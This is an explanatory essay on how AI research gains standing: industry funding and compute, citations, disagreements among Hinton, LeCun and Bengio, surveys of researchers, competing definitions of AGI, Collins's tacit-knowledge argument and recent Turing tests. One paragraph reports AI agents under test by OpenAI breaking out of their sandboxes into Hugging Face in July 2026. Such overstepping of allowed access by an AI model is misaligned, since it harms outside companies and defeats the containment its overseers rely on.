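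Access to computing power seems to affect publication less than one might expect. For *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) collected 5,889 papers that eight conferences accepted between 2022 and 2024, all on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots. The median paper used four processors. At ICLR, the only one of the eight to release its rejected papers, accepted papers used somewhat more computing power on average than rejected ones, but the two distributions were very similar. These figures are rough, because only about one paper in six gave the number of processors. When Hao and colleagues asked authors directly, 46% of those they could check had used more than their paper suggested.

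Only 13.3% of the papers dealt with pre-training, the costly first stage of building a model, while almost half studied how finished models run. Pre-training papers also used significantly more processors than the rest. A group with four processors can't train a leading model even if it wants to, so researchers' interests don't fully explain their choice of topic, though some surely study finished models because they find them interesting. Meta's Llama models appeared most often in the papers, so what academics can study depends partly on what companies choose to release.

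More powerful hardware was associated with more citations. This could easily be a selection effect, because well-equipped institutions also tend to have famous staff and many applicants.

### Hiring

The most direct evidence for selection comes from hiring. Jurowetzki (2021), in *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)*, found that researchers were more likely to leave universities for companies if they worked on deep learning or had a higher average citation impact. Many went from elite universities to Google, Microsoft and Facebook. *The De-democratization of AI* (2020) describes companies paying such people salaries in the millions and buying dozens of start-ups mainly for their staff. If companies hire researchers who are already widely cited, company papers will look influential even if working for a company adds nothing to the researchers' influence.

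Jurowetzki therefore used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares changes instead of levels, to estimate the effect of moving to a company. If researchers who moved went from 50 citations a year to 70, for example, while similar researchers who stayed went from 30 to 40, the movers would have gained 20 and the stayers 10, so the estimated effect of moving would be 10 citations a year. In Jurowetzki's actual data, the researchers' influence rose after the move and then declined as they spent longer in industry.

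Jurowetzki reads the decline as a sign that knowledge is becoming private. The decline could also occur because companies hire people at the peak of their careers, when most of them would soon have declined anyway. The method controls for lasting differences between people who move and people who stay, but not for differences in timing.

### Grants

Only about 15% of the papers in Hao and colleagues' collection named a type of funder. Of those, 85.5% had government money and 29.3% had company money (some had both). These shares may not hold for the other papers.

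Some of the more telling evidence on whether company grants change the topics that researchers study comes from a neighbouring field, social media research. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) found industry ties in 49% of the research it covers. These ties are common in research on how users share misinformation but sparse in research on how the platforms themselves work, where one would expect to find harm caused by their design. There are also nearly twice as many papers on misinformation sharing as on how platforms work. The pattern is consistent with company money drawing attention away from the platforms, though the paper acknowledges that it can't definitively show this.

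Company funding could change the field even if the companies only found people who already studied misinformation, and no researcher changed topic for the money. Researchers with grants can hire students and run more studies, so the topic that companies favor may grow while the other does not. If we only follow individual researchers, we could mistake this effect for harmless selection.

Public funding also influences what researchers study. Allen and Taufer point out that when professors need grants for promotion, they may reasonably pursue what is fundable over what they think is most important. This pressure has probably increased, because the share of applications that the US National Science Foundation funds fell from 26% to 19% in the 2025 fiscal year. Comparisons between company-funded and publicly funded research should therefore account for funders' influence on both.

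### Datasets and benchmarks

Companies collect data through their products on a scale that universities can't match. WhatsApp users, for example, sent about 100 billion messages a day in 2020, according to Brookings. *The De-democratization of AI* argues that large private datasets let companies train more accurate models, which would matter a great deal in a field that ranks methods by accuracy.

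Brookings also reports that companies, alone or with universities, held the best score on 26% of 20 benchmarks in 2013 and on 90% by 2022. These figures don't show who chose the benchmarks or whether private data made the difference, since the winners also had more hardware and had hired many of the best researchers. Brookings cites work suggesting that results on popular benchmarks influence what researchers try next. If so, companies gain some influence over the direction of research just by holding the records, but the evidence that this affects the content of research is weaker than the evidence that computing power does.

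### Permission to publish

Companies can also keep results to themselves. Stanford HAI reports that developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 and made it open source for four. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the parameter count, training dataset size or training time for several of their most resource-intensive models.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores developers out of 100 for how much they reveal. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but the two numbers aren't strictly comparable because the 2025 index covered some new companies and, as Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* explains, changed its criteria. Companies still tend to publish evaluations of their models' abilities and risks, but they say little about their methods.

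Companies also contributed fewer of the year's 100 most-cited AI papers in 2024 (six) than in 2022 (19). Gnewuch and Ruas, who saw company-funded papers lose ground after 2020, suspect that companies are turning to reports on their own websites. Neither trend proves that managers refused permission to publish. Employees may have been too busy with products to write papers, and the list of most-cited papers changes as citations build up. Citation databases also don't include papers that companies block.

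Withholding results also affects the citation comparison. A company that publishes only its most impressive findings will have a high average citation count, and part of its advantage over universities could come from leaving its weaker work unpublished.

This matters for forecasts of human-level AI because outsiders have to take more on trust, often from people with a stake in the answer. Outsiders can still estimate how much computing power went into a model and test the models that companies release.

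### Is company dominance good for AI research?

Critics say that company dominance narrows research. The Brookings group cites a study which found that private-sector researchers concentrate on deep learning that needs a lot of data and computing power, and neglect its social effects and uses such as health care. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) reviews studies that found company research expanding while AI research as a whole narrowed. These findings suggest the critics may be right, but both trends could have happened because deep learning worked so well. University researchers had their own reasons to take it up after 2012.

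One argument for corporate funding is that it pays for experiments no university could run. *Who is leading in AI?* (2023) credits companies with almost all of the most compute-intensive training runs and with many of the algorithms used in today's leading models. Google researchers developed and published the best-known of these, the Transformer, in 2017. Meta created PyTorch, a software library that university researchers use widely. The critics at Brookings acknowledge that the Transformer was basic research, and they doubt that universities could ever do only basic research and companies only applied work.

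*The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (2024) compares the impact and novelty of papers by university, company and mixed teams. No type of team did best on both measures. If that is right, the field would be worse off if it lost either its universities or its companies.

Critics of corporate funding have better evidence that it makes research more secretive than that it narrows what researchers study. Companies visibly publish less about their largest models than they used to, but nobody knows what researchers would have studied if the money had come from somewhere else. Critics and defenders of corporate funding could both be mostly right, since a company may run an experiment that no university could afford and then keep the result to itself.

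The Brookings group wants governments to give academics enough computing power to build models in the public interest, and enough access to audit the companies' systems. A US task force proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years on a national AI research resource, and a pilot version supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. In September 2026 the National Science Foundation awarded $35 million for a centre to run a permanent version. That won't pay for a rival to the companies' largest models, but auditing a model costs much less than training one.

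The group's own project takes money from Microsoft, IBM and Accenture, as the article discloses at the end. These funders presumably had little to gain from a warning about the power of large technology companies. In this case the funding is, if anything, a reason to take the article more seriously, even for a reader who usually distrusts company-funded research.

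## How do researchers gain standing, and whose opinions carry weight?

Deep learning researchers can gain recognition faster than most scientists, because a record score on a well-known benchmark impresses people the day it appears. Koch and Peterson contrast this with what they call organic evaluation, in which scientists slowly decide a paper's worth by using or ignoring it, weighing its novelty, robustness and cost. Even a funder who knows little about the subject can read a benchmark score, and Koch and Peterson think this helped AI research absorb new talent quickly.

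Researchers also gain standing by publishing at a few conferences, chiefly NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. Surveyors use these papers to decide who counts as an expert. AI Impacts sent its 2016 and 2022 surveys only to researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML. For the 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, it added three more conferences and a journal. Where the surveyors checked, authors from the original two conferences held opinions very similar to those of the whole sample, so the change probably mattered little.

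Working at a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable AI systems) also raises a researcher's standing, which is unusual for a profession. Koch and Peterson cite the sociologist Andrew Abbott, who argued in 1981 that the highest-status members of a profession are those best able to keep away from the people who use their expertise. In AI, some of the most sought-after jobs are at companies that sell chatbots, probably because only those companies have the computers for the largest experiments.

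### Citations and the Matthew effect

Under Merton's Matthew effect, recognition brings further recognition, so citations should concentrate on a few papers. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024) found that they do in AI, where the top 20% of papers receive about 80% of the citations and the top half about 95%. Papers in the top fifth therefore average about four times as many citations as AI papers overall, and those in the bottom half about a tenth as many.

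The usual measure of such inequality is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every paper has the same number of citations and close to 1 if a single paper has nearly all of them. The two figures above imply a Gini coefficient of at least 0.66. Citations to papers that don't use AI are less concentrated. The sample covers AI papers from across the sciences, so the figure for machine learning alone may differ.

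Lopsided citation counts don't prove that the Matthew effect is at work, since a few papers may be much better than the rest. But luck can also produce them. Suppose two equally good papers start with one citation each, and every later author cites one of them, with a probability proportional to the citations it already has. If the first author picks paper A, the next is twice as likely to pick A as B. In the long run, A's share of the citations is equally likely to settle at any value between 0 and 100%, so there is a 40% chance that one of the papers ends up with at least 80%.

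At a data-mining conference in 2017, Andrew Tomkins and two colleagues tested whether knowing who wrote a paper affects how reviewers judge it. Two of each paper's reviewers could see the authors' names and two could not. Those who saw the names were more likely to recommend papers by famous authors and papers from leading universities and companies. They may have been using names as a clue to quality, and that clue may often be right, but an unknown author with an equally good paper is still at a disadvantage.

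Famous people also get credit for other people's predictions. In November 2026, the headline of NTV's Turkish news report *Yapay zekanın babasından yeni uyarı. "İnsanlık kontrolünü 3 yılda kaybedebilir"* (2026) credited "the father of AI", Geoffrey Hinton, with warning that humanity could lose control within three years. According to the article, the warning came from Paul Christiano, a safety researcher speaking at a Toronto lecture series named after Hinton. Hinton had only called Christiano's estimate worrying and recalled his own, that AI could overtake human intelligence within ten years. Field (2026) avoided this mistake in *'Sock puppets'*, a report on the same lectures that names both men at the start.

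### Three laureates who disagree

Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for their work on deep learning. In 2024 Hinton also shared the Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield for work on neural networks. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind received part of that year's chemistry prize for a deep learning system that predicts the shapes of proteins. These are the most prestigious researchers in the field, and they disagree about where it is heading.

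Hinton expects AI to become smarter than people in three to ten years, according to a November 2026 report in the Indian newspaper Amar Ujala. He also endorses other researchers' estimates of a more than 10% chance that AI will wipe out humanity within a decade. In an interview relayed by Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a 'Corrupt, Senile Felon'*, he said that he gives numbers to show that the risk is serious, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. He doesn't seem to intend the figure as a precise forecast. Hinton knows that his reputation gives his warnings weight. He left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely, and Portfolio's *Vérfagyasztó figyelmeztetés a Nobel-díjas tudóstól* (2026) reports that he feels a duty to sacrifice his professional reputation to warn people.

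LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he is not worried "at all" about extinction. He also doubts that the current approach will produce human-level AI. At a summit in February 2026, he called AGI overhyped and said that language models lack the "world models", or internal pictures of how the world works, that human-level reasoning needs (Panda, 2026, *India AI Impact Summit 2026*). Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, shares Hinton's concern, according to Forlini, who describes LeCun as the only one of the three who isn't deeply concerned.

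Hinton and LeCun drew opposite lessons from the same event. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hinton compared this to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and expects a "Chernobyl" this year or next. LeCun said the agents had done exactly what they were asked, and blamed leaky sandboxes, the isolated environments meant to contain such tests.

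Going with the majority of the laureates would settle little, as Goldman's ratio shows. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each laureate would assert that AI poses a serious risk of extinction in 80% of the cases where it does and 40% of those where it doesn't. An assertion then has a ratio of 2, and a denial has a ratio of 20% ÷ 60%, or one third. Two assertions and one denial give 2 × 2 × ⅓ = 4/3, so a reader who began at even odds ends at 57%. If Bengio only echoed Hinton, his assertion would have a ratio of 1 and the reader would end at 40%. Both results are close to even odds, which matters more than the exact figures. Bengio and Hinton did both raise the alarm soon after ChatGPT came out, but they could have reached the same conclusion separately by looking at the same chatbot.

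Each side also questions the other's motives, though motives are not evidence for or against extinction. LeCun says that many people in AI safety have an agenda, by which he means effective altruism, a philosophical movement that has long worried about AI. Hinton says that the heads of some leading AI companies know the risks and care only about money. LeCun himself now runs a company, AMI Labs, that is betting on an alternative to today's language models.

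Researchers' employers don't fully explain their views either. The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* reports that Hassabis thinks AGI is possible within five years. Oriol Vinyals, who also works at Google and co-leads its Gemini models, was more guarded and said that today's models still can't learn from experience or produce real breakthroughs.

### When is technical standing evidence of foresight?

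Building a technology and predicting its future are different skills. In 2016 Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Hospitals are still training them. In January 2022 LeCun said that no language model trained on text, however powerful, would ever learn that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table. About a year later, chatbots were correctly answering what would happen to the object. Two wrong predictions are too few to establish a track record, but since Hinton overestimated AI and LeCun underestimated it, they give no reason to trust the optimist about AI's abilities over the doubter, or the reverse.

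Experts also find it hard to predict results in their own specialities. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, struggled to guess which of two research ideas had worked better. The test had 45 pairs of ideas in five topics, with five researchers per topic. Of the researchers, 68% had published on the topic they judged, but they spent only about nine minutes on each pair and might have done better with more time.

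Forecasting skill is real, but a forecaster's track record measures it more directly than a prize does. *Superforecasters* are people who have been unusually accurate in forecasting tournaments, mostly about world politics. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) cites a study in which they kept up their performance for several years, which luck would not explain. People who aren't famous can also forecast AI progress well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* looked at a group it loosely describes as junior AI professionals. It found that their median forecasts of benchmark scores related to AI research were mostly right, though they were forecasting only one year ahead, on questions with clear answers.

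A prize-winning researcher's opinion should carry the most weight on questions close to the work that earned the prize, such as whether a way of training networks is likely to improve with scale. It should carry more weight still if the researcher has made many such predictions and seen how they turned out. Nobody has that experience with predicting the first arrival of human-level AI, because it can happen only once. Its date also depends on investment, chip supply and politics, which are outside the expertise that the Turing Award recognizes.

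### What researchers think their colleagues think

A few well-known people may not represent the views of most AI researchers. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) argue in *What are AI researchers worried about?* that debate about AI amplifies the views of a handful of technology leaders and prominent scientists. They cite evidence from the sociology of technology that the people closest to a technology tend to be less certain about it than those one step removed. In mid-2024 they invited 99,516 people who had published AI papers to take a survey, and they analysed 4,260 replies, from about 4% of those invited.

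O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% named existential risk, while the most common answers were malicious use (11%), misuse (10%) and misinformation (9%). The team presents this as a corrective to the prominence of extinction in public debate, and it does show that other worries are more common among researchers. But the remaining 97% don't necessarily dismiss the danger, since someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% may still worry more about fraud. Another 4% named alignment and control (keeping AI systems to human aims), which the team counted separately from existential risk.

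In an earlier survey, *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) asked people in NLP whether they agreed with each of about 30 contested statements, and then what share of the field they thought would agree. For the second question, respondents chose one of five bands, from 0–20% to 80–100%. The survey, called the NLP Community Metasurvey, ran in May and June 2022, some months before ChatGPT was released. It was aimed at anyone who had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main conferences in the previous three years, and got 327 usable replies from a population of 6,323, or about 5%.

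| Statement | Share who agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing methods could solve practically any important problem in NLP | 17% | 47% |
| The field focuses too much on scale | 72% | 58% |
| The field focuses too much on benchmark scores | 88% | 65% |
| NLP should draw more on neighbouring sciences | 82% | 53% |
| Language models could understand language in some non-trivial sense | 51% | 49% |
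| Most research on explainable models is on the wrong track | 50% | 36% |

The gap on scaling, 30 percentage points, was the largest in the survey. When members of a group misjudge what the group thinks, psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance. The classic case is Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller's 1993 study of drinking at Princeton. As *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) summarises it, students rated themselves as less comfortable with campus drinking than they believed the average student was. Such a norm can survive even if most people privately dislike it, because each thinks the others approve. Michael and colleagues describe how this could happen in research. A young scientist might avoid a topic she thinks important because she expects reviewers not to value it, and her silence would then make the topic look unpopular to everyone else.

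Ignorance could explain part of the result, but not all of it. Somebody with no idea what colleagues think will probably choose the middle band, which pulls the average guess towards 50%. For the statement about scaling, that would produce almost exactly the average guess that Michael and colleagues found. But half of the respondents thought that explicit representations of linguistic structure would be necessary for some important problems, and 51% said the same of expert-designed assumptions built into a system. The average guesses for these two statements were at least 12 points too low, so they were further from 50% than the true figures. Researchers do seem to have underestimated the field's support for such ideas.

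The sample may also be unrepresentative. Respondents were mostly academics, 58% were in the United States (compared with 35% of members of the field's main association), and 37% had heard of the survey through Twitter. But the average guess of 47% could be right about the whole field only if people who rejected the statement on scaling were more than four times as likely to respond as those who accepted it. Some bias of this kind is plausible, but a difference that large seems unlikely.

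Nobody appears to have repeated the survey. A later one on researchers' beliefs, *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (2025), cites it but mentions no repeat. The closest substitute is AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, which reports a 2024 survey of about 125 alignment researchers, recruited almost entirely through two online forums. Most did not expect AGI within five years but thought their colleagues did. They were accurate about which research directions their colleagues found promising. Pluralistic ignorance evidently doesn't affect every question, and colleagues' forecasts may be easier to misjudge than their research preferences because people can see what their colleagues work on.

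A mistaken idea of what others believe may be easy to correct. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) cites studies in which people quickly changed their behaviour once researchers told them what their group really thought. But knowing what a group thinks does not show whether the group is right. In 2022 most NLP researchers doubted that scaling would be enough, and language models have since improved greatly, partly through scaling.

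### Three critics

In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote a paper for the RAND Corporation called *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, which compared AI researchers to alchemists whose early successes would never lead to gold. Papert answered with a memo subtitled *A Budget of Fallacies*. Dreyfus later said that AI researchers at MIT, where he taught, were afraid to be seen having lunch with him. In 1967 a chess program beat him, which delighted people who thought he had said this was impossible.

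Dreyfus was right that the field's leaders were promising too much. Newell and Simon predicted in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and it took 39. He was also right that programmers would struggle to write common sense down as explicit facts and rules, a problem that later caused many expert systems to fail. But he thought good chess depended on a human feel for the board that searching through possible moves could not replace, and in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov largely by searching through possible moves. That result doesn't settle his separate argument that intelligence needs a body. He eventually found an audience. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* mentions him as a keynote speaker at a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, where most participants did no technical work.

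Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht made a similar complaint from inside the field. They received the Test of Time award at the NeurIPS conference in December 2017 for an earlier paper, and Rahimi said in the acceptance speech that machine learning had become alchemy. He conceded that alchemists had invented useful things, such as glassmaking techniques, but objected that machine learning researchers relied on tricks they couldn't explain while their systems were moving into health care and public debate. LeCun replied on Facebook that the charge was insulting and wrong. He argued that engineers had often built things before anyone understood them, just as the steam engine came before thermodynamics. He added that an attitude like Rahimi's had once led researchers to abandon neural networks despite good evidence that they worked.

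Later evidence supported one of Rahimi's examples. Batch normalization rescales the numbers passing between a network's layers, and researchers commonly said that it worked by keeping the distribution of those numbers stable. In 2018 Shibani Santurkar and colleagues at MIT deliberately made the distribution unstable and found that batch normalization still helped. In the following years the field advanced without a theory, as LeCun had said it could, but Rahimi was mainly worried about trust. Nobody shut him out for his criticism. He got to speak because he had won a prize, and a doctoral student with the same complaint would have had trouble being heard.

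Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued since at least 2012 that deep learning is too weak at abstraction and reasoning, and that engineers should combine it with symbolic methods. Prominent people in the field, including LeCun, have ridiculed him. Even so, Bengio debated him in public in 2019, and Marcus testified before the US Senate in 2023 alongside Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Critics can also gain standing from their criticism, because journalists want someone to present the opposing view.

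Marcus warned early that language models would state falsehoods fluently, and by 2024 one of O'Donovan and colleagues' respondents had named this as their biggest worry. He has been less accurate about timing. In March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, he published the essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, and later models handled many of the questions he had used to show the failures of earlier ones. The evidence on his proposed remedy, combining neural networks with symbolic methods, is mixed. In 2024 Google DeepMind reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad with systems that paired neural networks with formal proof software. A year later, a version of Gemini reached gold-medal standard by writing its proofs in ordinary language.

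LeCun now makes a related complaint himself. In an interview relayed by Antena 3's *„Este un dezastru”. Pionierul AI care a primit „Nobelul” informaticii avertizează*, he accused Silicon Valley of a "herd effect" that leaves little room for alternatives to language models. Semafor's *AI 'godfather' LeCun slights Meta's superintelligence chief Wang* (2026) called his doubts about scaling more or less the consensus. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 members of an AI association in which 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI.

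More NLP researchers may have agreed with Marcus in 2022 than it appeared. 51% of them wanted expert-designed assumptions, and the question they were answering gave symbolic systems as one example, which is close to his own position. Their colleagues underestimated how many held this view, which would have made Marcus look more like a crank than he was. He was still often wrong about what the next models could do.

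## What counts as human-level AI, and must a machine join human society to reach it?

No institution has the authority to declare that human-level AI has arrived. Companies, benchmark designers and survey researchers use different definitions, so a system could meet one but not the others.

### Who decides?

The question came up in September 2026, when OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra and announced that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3", meaning that the benchmark had become too easy to be useful. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games without instructions. People can solve all of them, but the best AI model scored about 0.5% when the benchmark came out in March. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reported two scores for Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model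 to the games, and 99.9% with another harness that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's working context. The foundation uses the lower score to compare models and declined to call Astra AGI.

OpenAI can attract customers and investors with a high score, and a foundation that runs benchmarks has reason to say that there is more to measure. Neither motive shows who was right. They disagree partly about whether OpenAI's features count as part of the system being tested. But even someone who accepts the 99.9% score can consistently deny that Astra is AGI, since skill at unfamiliar games could be necessary for human-level AI without being sufficient.

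Most definitions rely on tasks, economic value or breadth of ability. The AI Impacts surveys require machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by economic value, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted by the programmer Simon Willison in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, 2026). Baum counts any AI that can reason across a wide range of domains as AGI. ARC-AGI-3 is closest to these breadth-based definitions.

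Suppose a system can learn anything a person can, but costs more to run than the people it would replace. It has the breadth Baum asks for but fails the surveys' definition because it isn't cheaper. A system that does most paid work very well but can't learn a new board game could satisfy OpenAI's charter and fail the other two definitions.

For several years a lot of money depended on the definition. Under OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI existed, so OpenAI had a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft had a reason to object. The charter's definition is too vague for a contract. The Information reported in December 2024 that, according to documents, the companies had agreed to define AGI as systems able to generate the maximum profit due to OpenAI's earliest investors, about $100 billion. This is easier to check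 than the charter's definition, but it has little to do with human abilities, because a company could earn that much from systems well below human level or lose money on human-level AI.

In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent expert panel would now have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, and that Microsoft's rights to models and products would run through 2032 even if the panel confirmed it (Microsoft, 2025). The companies then seem to have dropped the AGI clause on 27 April 2026. Under the terms published that day, Microsoft keeps a non-exclusive licence through 2032, and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison infers from that phrase that the clause is gone, and the technology site The Verge reached the same conclusion.

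### Collins's argument

Harry Collins, a British sociologist who has studied gravitational-wave physicists for 45 years, defines success socially. He is interested in machines that can take a person's place in society without anyone noticing the difference, and calls such a machine a "social prosthesis". Collins (2018), in *Artifictional intelligence*, argued that deep learning alone will not produce one. His argument goes roughly like this:

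1. Language carries the knowledge that members of a society share.
2. People learn that knowledge by taking part in the society.
3. Deep learning systems don't take part. They only process records of what people have said and done.
4. Deep learning alone therefore can't reach human level.

Collins compares a fluent speaker to a thermometer in a liquid, because the way people speak changes with their society just as the thermometer's reading changes with the liquid. In the BCS interview *Artifictional intelligence*, he said that AI's builders are trying to reproduce the human brain, although human intelligence is essentially collective.

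Much of what a society knows is tacit, meaning that people know it but can't fully put it into words. Most adults can tell when a joke has gone too far, for instance, but would struggle to write down the rule. *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* (Collins, 2024) defines a social group as people who share tacit knowledge. By this standard, physicists are a group but people who wear shoelaces aren't. Anyone can pretend to be a shoelace wearer, but someone who pretends to be a physicist in front of physicists will soon say something odd.

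Collins can speak the language of gravitational-wave physics fluently without being able to do the work, an ability he calls *interactional expertise*. He can't build a gravitational-wave detector, but he has spent decades talking to the people who do. He tested his ability with an imitation game, in which a judge puts written questions to a real member of a group and to an impostor, without knowing which is which. He reports that he passed convincingly twice, and Baum's review confirms that the physicists couldn't tell him from one of their own.

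Collins describes language models as ingenious extensions of the predictive text on a phone. While writing his 2024 article, he invented a country called "typlop grubston" and mentioned its mountains a few times. His word processor soon began to suggest the name when he typed a question about the highest mountain. It had picked up a pattern in his text, and would have done so whether or not the country existed.

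The fourth line of the argument follows from the third only if people's way of acquiring shared knowledge is the only way. Collins's own success casts doubt on that assumption, because he learned to talk like a physicist without doing any physics. Conversation can evidently substitute for practice, and a critic may ask why a vast amount of text couldn't substitute for conversation.

Collins argues that experts never write down some of what matters most. In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, Collins and Thorne (2026) describe a survey in which Collins sent gravitational-wave physicists a paper attacking the standard design of their detectors. The physicists ignored it, even though its author was a university physics professor and one respondent called it professionally done. They had never heard of the journal or the author, the journal's contributors mostly cited each other,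 and the style seemed slightly wrong. They had learned to notice such things largely by talking with colleagues. Collins and Thorne argue that a language model can't learn this way, or at least doesn't at present, because it has no access to the talk within closed groups of experts.

*Large language models eroding science understanding* (2026) reports a similar test with questions about gravitational waves. ChatGPT's answers agreed with the experts', while models built on papers from viXra, an online archive popular with fringe physicists, agreed with the fringe physicists. This supports Collins's view that a model's answers depend on which records it has. But experts settled the basic questions about gravitational waves years ago and wrote the answers down, so ChatGPT's success is little evidence of how it would handle a dispute that physicists are still having in conversation.

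### Does a machine need a body?

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought that human understanding depends on having a body. *Why general artificial intelligence will not be realized* revives his argument that computers are not "in the world". Dreyfus gave the example of a chair, which people recognise as something to sit on because they get tired and their legs bend in a certain way. No list of shapes and measurements captures this.

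Collins thinks Dreyfus overstated the point, because people born with severe physical disabilities can become completely fluent. Someone who has never walked can talk sensibly about a tiring walk after hearing others talk about theirs. Baum reports that Collins still entertains the idea of a humanlike robot. People bond over meals, so a machine may need to do something like eating to join them.

Baum is more doubtful that much of this is necessary. In a survey published in 2011, he and two colleagues asked AGI experts whether AGI would need a physical robot, a simulated one in a virtual world, or only a text or voice connection. Most said that text or voice would probably be enough. Baum suspects they were right, though he calls the question hard to resolve. Selection may also have influenced the answers, since people who believe that intelligence requires a body have less reason to make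 a career of software.

A Turing test among rock climbers gives Dreyfus some support. A Turing test, which the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, is an imitation game in which the impostor is a machine. According to *Cultural Competence in Context* (Segersven and Henttonen, 2026), the language model got the slang and facts of climbing right but couldn't talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. It may have failed because it had no body, or because climbers rarely write about fear the way they talk about it. Collins would presumably favour the second explanation. Letting climbers question a non-climber who had spent years in their company would help decide between the two.

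### A cricket phrase

Collins's best-known example is "I field at short leg". In cricket, short leg is a position close to the batter, and the sentence means that the speaker stands there when the other team bats. Collins used Google Translate to translate the sentence into another language and back into English. It came back unchanged from Hindi and Afrikaans, both spoken where cricket is popular. It came back from French as "I plant with short leg" and from Chinese as "I'm on short legs".

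Baum tried it again for his 2020 review, translating through Chinese, and got "I am in short leg field". He doesn't follow cricket or know what a short leg is, but he could see that the program had turned a verb into a noun. He concluded that deep learning had no internal model of grammar, let alone of cricket, and that Collins was probably right that it couldn't master language.

The example is weaker than it looks, for two reasons. First, a round trip can succeed by accident, because a program that translates word for word may produce nonsense in French and then turn it back into perfect English. Second, the meaning of "short leg" isn't tacit, since English reference works explain cricket's fielding positions at length, with diagrams. Google Translate failed because it matched phrases across languages and had few French sentences about cricket to match. A language model trained on the English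 explanations can describe the position in French even if French people hardly ever mention it, so today's models would very likely pass. Their training data may also include discussions of this sentence, which has been in print since 2018. A fairer test of Collins's argument would use an expression that the members of one village team use among themselves and have never written down.

### Have the machines refuted him?

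Language models have since passed several Turing tests. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports the best-known result. Each judge chatted for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time, then said which was the person. A judge who guessed at random would mistake the machine for the person half the time.

| System | How often judges took it for the human |
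|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, told to adopt a humanlike persona | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1, with the same instructions | 56% |
| ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 21% |

Judges therefore took GPT-4.5 for the human more often than they chose the actual human. But Segersven and Henttonen point out that the models passed only with an elaborate prompt written by researchers, and that all the tests were in English with participants in the United States. They reasoned that if passing depends on written records, a model should do worse in Finland, because there is less Finnish text to learn from and everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the formal written language. They preregistered the prediction that Finnish judges would identify the machine.

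In May 2026, 36 people played their version online. Each judge sent questions to another participant and to ChatGPT 5.2, saw both answers side by side, and had to ask at least three questions before giving a final verdict. To keep their own knowledge of Finland out of the machine's performance, Segersven and Henttonen asked the model to write its own instructions. They added only a requirement that its answers be about as long as the human's. They scored the verdicts with an identification ratio:

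IR = (correct − incorrect) ÷ (correct + incorrect + undecided)

A ratio of 1 means that every judge was right, and guessing would produce a ratio of 0. The judges gave 17 correct verdicts, 16 incorrect and 3 undecided. The ratio was therefore (17 − 16) ÷ 36, or about 0.03, which meant that the model had passed and the prediction was wrong.

The result is less precise than it sounds because there were so few judges. The reported spread of the scores implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.30 to 0.36. If the true ratio were 0.36, judges who made up their minds would be right about two-thirds of the time, so the experiment can't rule out that Finns have a moderate ability to spot the machine.

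In 23 exchanges, the judges cited colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human. They were right in only two, because the model was usually the one writing colloquially. One judge asked what advice the players would give their ten-year-old selves. The human suggested taking up exercise earlier and buying Bitcoin at 18. The model said not to worry so much about what others think, and the judge took it for the human because it had left out a comma and used a slangy verb. Judges did better when they considered whether an answer expressed a personal history, or when they used what they knew about the weaknesses of language models.

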